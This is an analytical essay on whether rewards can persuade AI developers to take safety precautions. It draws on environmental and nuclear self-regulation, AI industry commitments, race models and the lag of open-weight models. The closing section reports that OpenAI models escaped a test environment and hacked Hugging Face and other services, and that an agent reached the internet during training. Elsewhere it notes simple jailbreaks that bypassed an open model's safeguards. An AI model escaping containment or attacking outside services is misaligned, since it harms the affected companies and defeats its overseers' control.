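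Political goodwill may matter more to a leading lab than the contracts themselves, because the same government writes the rules for AI companies. Anthropic kept seeking cooperation after the government cut it off. It briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing the model outside the company, and offered national security customers free help protecting critical software. In April, Amodei had talks with White House officials that the company called productive. Anthropic may have done this because it considers the security work important, but it clearly wanted something from the relationship other than immediate revenue.

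Government goodwill is an unreliable reward for safety because officials can withdraw it for other reasons. Anthropic kept two limits for about two years, and in that time the government cleared it for classified work and praised Claude's performance. The company lost its standing within days of refusing to drop them. To influence a lab's plans for its next model, a government would have to tie its favour to a published standard and keep that standard in place long enough for the lab to rely on it.

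## Do large or small firms join voluntary safety schemes?

In several of the best-studied voluntary schemes, the largest and most visible firms joined first. If rewards for safe conduct mattered most to small firms, we would expect large firms to join last, so this is the best evidence against the idea that leaders don't care about such rewards. But a firm can join a scheme without being bound by it, so we also have to look at which firms improved.

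### Why a company would pay to join a club

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), describe voluntary schemes as clubs. A member does more for the public than the law requires and in return can use the club's name. Customers, neighbours and regulators can seldom see how a factory is run, so they treat membership as a sign of good conduct. Non-members can be excluded from this reputation, but any number of members can share it.

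A club has to attract members and stop them from shirking once they join. Potoski and Prakash classify clubs by how they prevent shirking. The strictest clubs use outside audits, publish the results and punish members that fail. Weaker clubs only require an audit, and some do not check at all.

A little algebra shows why the checks matter so much. Let V be what membership is worth to a firm beyond any substitute, F the cost of the paperwork, and M the cost of actually doing what the club asks. Suppose the club catches and expels a shirker with probability q. A member that complies gains V − F − M, and a member that shirks gains (1 − q)V − F on average. Complying is the better choice only if

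qV > M.

If membership is worth $10 million and the required measures cost $2 million, the club has to catch more than a fifth of its shirkers. If it never checks, a firm that cares only about the reward will do the paperwork and nothing else, however valuable the reputation is.

Club theory makes no clear prediction about whether large or small firms should value membership more. A well-known company has more reputation to protect and attracts more attention from campaigners and regulators, but an unknown company may gain more from membership because buyers have no other reason to trust it. The cost of joining favours large firms, which can spread the expense of paperwork over more sales.

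### Who joined the environmental schemes, and who improved

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The programme, called 33/50 after its targets, offered public recognition and technical advice. Companies could set their own goals, and those that missed them faced no penalty. Nearly 1,300 joined.

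Seema Arora and Timothy Cason's *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?* (1996) compared the companies that accepted the EPA's invitation with those that did not. The largest companies with the largest releases were the most likely to join. Participation was also higher in industries that deal directly with consumers, which suggests that companies valued the recognition. However, the EPA first wrote to about 600 companies with the largest releases and only later to thousands of smaller ones, so the pattern partly reflects whom the agency tried hardest to recruit.

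Releases halved a year ahead of schedule, but economists disagree about how much of the fall the programme caused. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied 123 publicly traded chemical companies between 1991 and 1993. After allowing for possible differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they found that joining led to a significant fall in releases. It also lowered members' current return on investment, so the cuts seem to have cost them money.

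Later studies were less encouraging. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) noted that the law was already phasing out 2 of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. When she excluded those two, the programme did not appear to reduce emissions in most industries. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) attributed the fall in emissions to a trend that was already under way. On that reading, many large companies received recognition for joining without the programme constraining what they did.

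Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own scheme, is an even clearer case of companies joining without improving their safety. American chemical companies adopted it in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The industry's main trade association required its members to join the scheme and follow six codes of practice, but for more than a decade it neither required outside audits nor seriously punished members that ignored the codes.

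In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed about 3,600 factories from 1987 to 1996, some with owners in the scheme and some without. They compared each factory's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with the level expected for its size and industry. Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more by this measure. After the scheme began, they also improved more slowly. Companies with poor records may have joined because they had the most to gain from a good name and the scheme did not force them to improve.

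ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 1996, produced better results with only modest checks. A certified factory must set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them and pass an outside audit, but the standard doesn't limit how much it may pollute, and the audit results can stay private. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,700 American factories covered by the Clean Air Act. They found that certified factories complied better with the law, even after adjusting for differences between the factories that joined and those that did not.

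Larger factories are generally more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification, but large companies have also imposed it on smaller ones. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to obtain certificates within a few years. A supplier that sold mostly to car makers had little choice because it depended on those customers, so its certificate is very weak evidence that it wanted the reputation certification brings. A large AI developer or cloud company could put similar pressure on the smaller firms it deals with.

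### How American nuclear operators came to inspect one another

Large companies have also joined a scheme that demanded a lot of them. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants, and every operator joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and experts from other operators, who spend around two weeks watching how people work. INPO then gives the plant a score from 1 to 5. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes an annual meeting at which the companies' chief executives learned one another's scores. INPO kept the scores from the public, so a poor score embarrassed an executive in front of the few dozen people whose opinion he or she probably cared about most.

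The nuclear operators' mutual insurer, now called NEIL, requires its members to belong to INPO and takes INPO's scores into account when it sets premiums. An operator that left INPO would lose this cover, and federal rules require about $1 billion of property insurance for each reactor site. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, but the owner's property insurance covered only $300 million, and the company also had to buy electricity to replace the plant's lost output. NEIL began in 1980 by covering the cost of replacement power and later became the main insurer of the plants themselves. It does not pay for harm to the public, which falls under a separate federal system.

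Large utilities could not easily avoid these arrangements, because they could not buy equivalent cover elsewhere or run their plants without insurance. A utility also could not protect itself just by running its own plants well. It shared a reputation with the other operators, and federal law requires every reactor owner to contribute if the harm to the public exceeds the liability insurance of the plant concerned. BP insured itself against large losses, so it was not exposed to a mutual insurer in this way.

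The most famous test involved a large company, Philadelphia Electric. INPO had criticised its Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. In March 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management and rejected its first recovery plans as inadequate. The president resigned in early 1988 and the chairman retired early. Rees treats the episode as proof of how much pressure the industry could apply, but it is equally good evidence of the limits of that pressure, since private criticism had failed until the regulator closed the plant.

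The typical American reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO deserves some of the credit for this improvement, but the regulator also tightened its rules and the operators gained experience.

AI developers lack most of what made this work:

- **Commercial rivalry.** In 1980 most American utilities had a regional monopoly, and state regulators usually let them recover the cost of safety work from customers. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to the utility in the next state. A lab that delays a model may lose some to a rival.
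- **Insurance.** No law requires an AI developer to hold catastrophe cover, and the mutual that Trout proposes does not exist.
- **Inspection.** INPO's experts can walk around a plant, and reactors change slowly. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that rely on confidential information. They also warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes, and that nobody can yet carry out audits strict enough to rule out serious deception by the developer.
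- **A regulator behind the club.** American law has no licence for frontier AI that an agency could withdraw. The European Union is closer. Its powers to examine models, restrict access to them and fine their developers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Like the nuclear operators, the labs are exposed to one another's mistakes, and they are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room. An accident might therefore push them towards something like INPO. But they would still compete for customers, which is probably the hardest of these differences to overcome.

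### How companies kept their promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-made images. The White House set up no system to check whether the companies kept these commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

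| When the company signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

(The study prints Adobe's score as 36.7%, but its group averages imply 50%.)

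Companies that signed earlier generally scored higher. They had slightly more time to publish documents, but both of the 2023 groups had at least 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign already had practices that fitted the commitments. If so, the scores mostly reflect which companies chose to join and are weak evidence of the effect of joining. The study has no scores from before July 2023 with which to check this.

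The six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Membership directly helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, but one point out of 30 explains only about 3 percentage points of the 33-point gap.

Money does not explain the ranking well. Apple, one of the world's richest companies, came last. Anthropic came second, although it was then tiny compared with Google or Microsoft. Inflection was in the first group to sign but scored less than half as much as OpenAI. The three smaller labs that built general-purpose models, Inflection, Cohere and Stability AI, averaged 39%. The highest-scoring companies had the most capable models or close ties to a developer of one, and they faced the most questions about safety in 2023. Club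 theory would predict roughly this pattern if attention, more than wealth, makes a good reputation valuable.

The method may also favour companies with large policy and communications teams. Some of the work of publishing evidence is the same for a lab of any size. A lab with 50 employees might protect its models well but publish nothing about it, and it would then score zero.

Companies scored best where compliance was visible or easy. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-made content, many only because they had no image or audio models for the commitment to cover. The lowest average score, 17%, was for securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero on this and none got full marks. Some may have kept their security measures secret for good reason, and a few of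 the 16 hardly developed models at all. Still, the formula for shirking predicts the least effort on security, because good security is expensive and outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has it.

### Who signed the European code?

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a more concrete reward. The EU's AI Act already obliges developers of these models to document them, respect copyright and, for the most advanced models, manage severe risks. The code, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those obligations. Companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission has also promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed,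 initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21:

- **Large companies and frontier developers:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow.
- **Smaller or more specialised developers:** these include Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias and WRITER, and make up most of the other 14.

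xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed at all, and neither have the leading Chinese developers.

Most signatories, then, are not very large firms. But smaller labs promised much less by signing. The safety chapter, the most demanding of the three, applies only to the few developers whose models are advanced enough to count as a systemic risk. Other developers mainly agree to fill in a standard form about their model and adopt a copyright policy. Small labs' signatures are therefore weak evidence that a reward can persuade them to take expensive precautions.

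Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also took on the safety chapter, and they had a large financial reason to stay on good terms with the Commission. Stan gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. At Anthropic's October 2026 run rate, 3% of a year's revenue is about $2.4 billion. Unlike a grant of computing time, lenient treatment becomes more valuable as a company grows. It is still valuable to a small lab, since €15 million would have been more than half of Mistral's annualized revenue in 2025 on Trout's figures.

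The law applies whether or not a developer signs, so signing changes less than it seems to. A company that would have to assess its models for severe risks anyway gives up little by promising to do it in the Commission's preferred way. The Commission also still scrutinizes companies that sign. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

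Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the law required. It has enough lawyers to prove compliance in its own way, an outside option that a startup would struggle to afford. But Google and Microsoft have the same option and signed, so wealth made Meta's refusal possible but was not the reason for it. xAI objected mainly to the copyright rules and called other parts of the code harmful to innovation. It accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks but refused those on copyright and transparency, which suggests that it found the safety rules the easiest of the three to accept.

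### Do leaders join only when joining is cheap?

Meta took a very different view of a later American scheme, a White House accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner and then drafted the text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) also traces the idea to that dinner, citing an anonymous source.

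The signatories promised internal safety controls, an external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures. The accord has no legal force, and *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (Euronews, 2026) contrasts it with Europe, where companies can be fined.

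Meta turned down a code backed by a regulator but helped write a pledge that had no such backing. This fits the earlier prediction that leaders will join when a standard requires tests and paperwork but no delay. At the $5 million assumed in the worked example, an audit would cost Anthropic about half an hour of revenue. Other motives could also explain Meta's choice. The pledge pleased a president who opposes strict regulation, and a company that writes the rules can leave out whatever it dislikes.

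But the low burden of joining is not enough to explain who joined. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting and did not sign, although they had signed both the 2023 commitments and the European code. No smaller lab signed either, but the event was for the heads of the largest companies. The list of members therefore partly reflects who was invited, as it did with the EPA's first 600 letters.

A fair way to test the argument about selective incentives is to judge, before looking at who joined, whether a scheme requires members to give up something they would otherwise keep. If we judged this afterwards, we could call every scheme that a leader joins undemanding, and the argument would be impossible to disprove. None of the three AI schemes obliges a signatory to postpone or cancel a model. The European code comes closest, because it requires a developer to assess severe risks and decide whether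 they are acceptable before releasing a model, but the developer makes that decision itself.

Leading AI companies want some of the rewards on offer, especially a good reputation and the favour of regulators, and they often take them up before smaller companies do. This refutes the version of the argument in which leaders don't care about the rewards. The claim that rewards don't make leaders hold back still stands, largely because no AI scheme has yet asked them to. The nuclear industry is a counterexample outside AI. Large companies there accepted inspections, poor scores and sometimes the loss of their top managers, but they had a regulator that could close their plants, an insurer they could not replace and no rivals waiting to take their customers.

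There is little evidence for the other half of the argument, that rewards bind smaller firms. Small companies mostly stayed out of 33/50 and Responsible Care, and the smaller labs did poorly on their White House commitments. They may have been below the band in the earlier model, in the range where paperwork costs more than the reward is worth. Car makers' suppliers did adopt ISO 14001 in large numbers, but their customers required them to.

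The accord may soon provide a better test. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each of the six companies has agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim for independent board members to have held a first compliance review by then. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. If an auditor reports a serious weakness shortly before a major release, the company will have to choose between its launch date and its standing in the club.

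## Does binding only the smaller labs help or hurt restraint by the leaders?

Even if rewards change only smaller labs' behavior, they could affect the leaders indirectly. A leader can slow down without losing its lead only if nobody is about to overtake it, so a scheme that held back its followers might give it time to be careful. But such a scheme might also burden the leaders' competitors while leaving the most dangerous models unrestricted. The effect depends largely on who the leaders' closest followers are, and most of them are not smaller labs.

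### How the gap between first and second affects safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

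Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

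s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that meets this condition, or full safety if Δ is at least e. In an invented example, three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7, and e = 0.5. "Slowing" a team means lowering its capability.

| Effect of the scheme | Gap between first and second | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Slows the third team by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
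| Slows the second team by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Slows the second team by 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Slows both followers by 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Slows only the leader by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Slowing the third team achieves nothing. Slowing the second team helps only until the third team becomes the leader's closest rival. Slowing the leader alone makes a disaster more likely, which is the strongest reason to want a scheme that binds followers.

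A safety standard could also work by stopping a follower from cutting corners. If the second team had to keep its safety at 0.5 or above, it could beat the leader only if the leader's safety rose above 0.7. The leader still couldn't raise its safety to 0.7, because the third team, which the standard doesn't cover, would start to undercut it at 0.6.

More teams usually mean more danger, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With e = 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 42% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. If capabilities range from 0 to 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take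 risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The model leaves out a lot. In it, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a follower that releases a dangerous AI system a few months later does no harm. Each team also chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond when a rival slows down.

### Would a bigger lead make the leader slow down?

The second team is usually another frontier leader. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability with 169 points, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 166. Anthropic took the lead in November with 174. Rewards that bound only smaller labs would not have changed the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI or Google.

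The smaller labs would matter more if the leaders agreed to slow down together, because the best developer outside the agreement would then determine how long the leaders could wait. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men as evidence that each firm would prefer to slow down if its rivals did. On this view, binding smaller labs is useful mainly as an addition to a deal among the leaders.

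Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that a bigger lead encourages restraint. It models two firms that can each pause, race or develop at any speed in between. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. When the danger is great enough, the leader may wait for the follower to catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety research does.

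In this model, a follower that slows down makes waiting less attractive to the leader, because waiting means giving up a profitable lead, and a bigger lead is more to lose. The leader's choice also depends on what the follower will do once it catches up. In one example, a leader that waits for a rival that never stops racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. A reward that only delayed the follower would not solve this problem, but a binding promise to stop racing once it caught up might.

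The two models give different results because they describe different kinds of restraint. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can use part of its lead for precautions and still win, much as a lab might spend a month on extra tests. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits until its lead is gone. A larger lead should therefore make short delays easier, but it could make a leader less willing to accept a long pause that lets others catch up.

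Only a little experimental evidence exists on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away but raised their risk of a setback. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. They were also more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so.

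If AI companies behave like the players in the study, a scheme that slowed followers might make the leader more careful but tempt any follower outside the scheme to take more risks. The evidence for this is weak, though. The researchers had planned to test whether the level of risk or players' attitudes to risk affected their choices, and found no support for either. They looked at race position only afterwards, and its effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

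### How close are the followers?

Most public estimates compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

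The gap in cybersecurity looks wider. Epoch AI's Barry compared models in October using a specialised index, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests earlier in the year and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

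| Measure | Open-weight model | How far behind? |
|---|---|---|
| General index, December (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| General index, December (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Cybersecurity index, October (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks, mid-2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks, mid-2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

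The estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities. A model can be good at general work but worse at long cyberattacks, which require many steps in a row. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old rival on short tasks, but only a nearly seven-month-old one when it had to work through a simulated company network. Epoch AI's general index showed an average gap of four months in early 2026, much closer to Raschka's figure than to Epoch's own cybersecurity estimate.

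The measured gap also depends on the date. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after Epoch AI had published its cybersecurity comparison. Kimi was 64 days behind at release, and the gap had grown to 93 days by early December only because no better open-weight model had appeared. Raschka also counts only models that the public could use, while Epoch AI's comparison includes Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which went to selected organisations. That made little difference in this case, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a similar score and came out in the same month. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the cybersecurity scores are based on only a few tests.

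On the general measure, a 30-day delay would use up about a third of the leaders' 93-day advantage over Moonshot. A six-month delay would leave them about three months behind if Moonshot kept improving at the pace the frontier had set. Persuading Moonshot to wait 30 days as well would give the leaders up to 30 more days, if Moonshot didn't use that time to train a better model.

Leaders may have more time than this suggests. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A follower that learns from the leaders' research, or trains on their models' answers, would also find it harder to keep its pace once the leaders stopped. But a leader that stopped alone would have less time than these figures imply, because its closest rivals are the other leaders.

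### Dangerous abilities appear first at the leaders

A scheme that binds only followers cannot prevent a leader from creating a new danger. AISI has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023 and has consistently found that the most capable models are closed. In April 2026, it found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. If the main fear is that a company will lose control of a new model during training or testing, slowing Z.ai or Moonshot gives little direct protection.

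If the main fear is misuse, followers matter much more. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI independently found the same basic ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

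The leader's head start gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get comparable tools. If Z.ai held back its weights for three more months in return for a reward, that period would lengthen even if no leader changed its plans. Delay is more valuable before an open-weight release than before a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw a model once people have copied it. So binding the smaller labs could reduce harm without making the leaders any more restrained.

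### Do safety standards keep new firms out?

Critics argue that leading companies support safety rules because the rules hurt their rivals. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture AI regulation. White House AI adviser David Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic in 2025. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, cites Doctorow and Horowitz, who warned in 2026 that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

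There is good evidence that costly rules can deter entrants. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the European Union's privacy law led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. A voluntary AI scheme would probably deter far fewer firms unless large customers insisted on certification, because the privacy law was compulsory and many app makers are tiny.

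It is harder to show that leaders support standards for this reason. LeCun's employer released open-weight models, which strict rules could have restricted, and Sacks was a technology investor, so neither was neutral. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models, but also said new rules should not slow smaller companies or open-source projects. Large companies may also want weaker rules for everyone. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, says competition leads the biggest providers to lobby for deregulation or set their own de facto standards. Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted the 2026 White House accord, which suggests that a leader can shape a standard to suit itself without making it expensive for others.

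The usual reply to the entry-barrier objection is to exempt small firms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Mistral and Cohere would have fallen well below the revenue limit on Trout's 2025 figures. The safety chapter of the European code also covers only the most advanced models. Anthropic's public support for the California law is hard to explain as an attempt to burden small competitors.

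Exemptions protect new firms from compliance costs, but a scheme that exempts small labs can't slow them down or make them more careful. Its designers must choose between sparing small labs and giving the leaders more time. Basing the threshold on a model's abilities instead of its developer's size would ease this conflict, because the scheme would cover a small lab only once its models became dangerous. The grantor could also pay for the audit, so that the lab bears only the delay.

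Exemptions are more complicated for a reward than for a law. If exempt labs automatically receive legal protection or access to contracts, the reward no longer gives them a reason to be safe. If they don't receive these benefits, they have to compete against certified rivals that do.

### Which followers could a reward reach?

Chinese developers are the closest open-weight followers, and a fairly small incentive might persuade them to delay. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. By the earlier compliance condition, a month's delay should cost each of them far less than either leader.

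Western institutions have little to offer the leading Chinese developers, which have not signed the European code. Immunity from American lawsuits and contracts with Western governments are worth little to a company that does most of its business in China. Compute would be a much stronger incentive. According to Bogaart and colleagues, only about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72% to the United States. However, American export controls exist partly to limit China's access to advanced chips, so the US government would be very reluctant to offer them as a reward.

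Rewarding followers with compute also has a drawback, because it helps them catch up. In the race model, a lab that accepted a one-month delay in return for enough chips to advance by two months would end up closer to the leader. The leader would then have less room for precautions. Insurance and legal protection have less of this effect.

Chinese authorities could offer their own rewards, and Chinese developers may have other reasons to wait. Z.ai, for example, initially withheld the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. There is no sign that a Western reward influenced Z.ai's decision. The weights were public by the time Fasano and colleagues published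 their tests in late September, so the delay was short.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that governments may also hesitate to restrain their own developers if they doubt that other countries will do the same. An American scheme that slowed only American followers could leave Moonshot and Z.ai as close to the frontier as before. The leaders would gain almost no extra time, because Amazon's Ergo was already about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi.

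Western governments have authority over Amazon and Meta, but both companies have their own data centres and cash, so they need most rewards almost as little as Google does. They may still be easier to persuade than the leaders, because a rich company that trails the frontier and earns little from its own models loses little by releasing them later. Amazon gives away Ergo's weights and makes most of its money elsewhere, so a month's delay would probably cost it very little. A modest gain in reputation or legal protection might be enough to persuade it to wait.

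That leaves labs such as Mistral, Cohere and Reflection AI, which have much more use for outside compute, insurance and government customers. None of them made the best open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison, worldwide or in the United States. A Western scheme could probably influence them most, but slowing them would give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hardly any extra time.

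## What has made leading labs slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the second half of 2026, although no scheme offered them a reward for it. OpenAI paused some of its training twice and cancelled a model shortly before its planned release. Anthropic postponed the training of its next model. Their reasons are the best available evidence of why a leading lab restrains itself, and of whether either company was trying to win or keep something that a grantor could withhold.

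### What the two companies stopped

| Decision | What stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause, disclosed on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | A hacking incident, and signs that a new model had dangerous cyber abilities | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run |
| OpenAI's second pause | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet during training | 20 September to 1 October |
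| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Poor results in alignment tests | Permanent, though a successor came out in November |
| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining planned for November | No incident, but a stricter internal standard | At least six weeks |

The first pause came after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the pause to early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might cross the company's own "critical" threshold for cyber abilities. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it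 meant to release, but it continued smaller training runs.

OpenAI writes that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total figure. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. Customers may hardly have noticed the pause. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and its revenue grew strongly that quarter.

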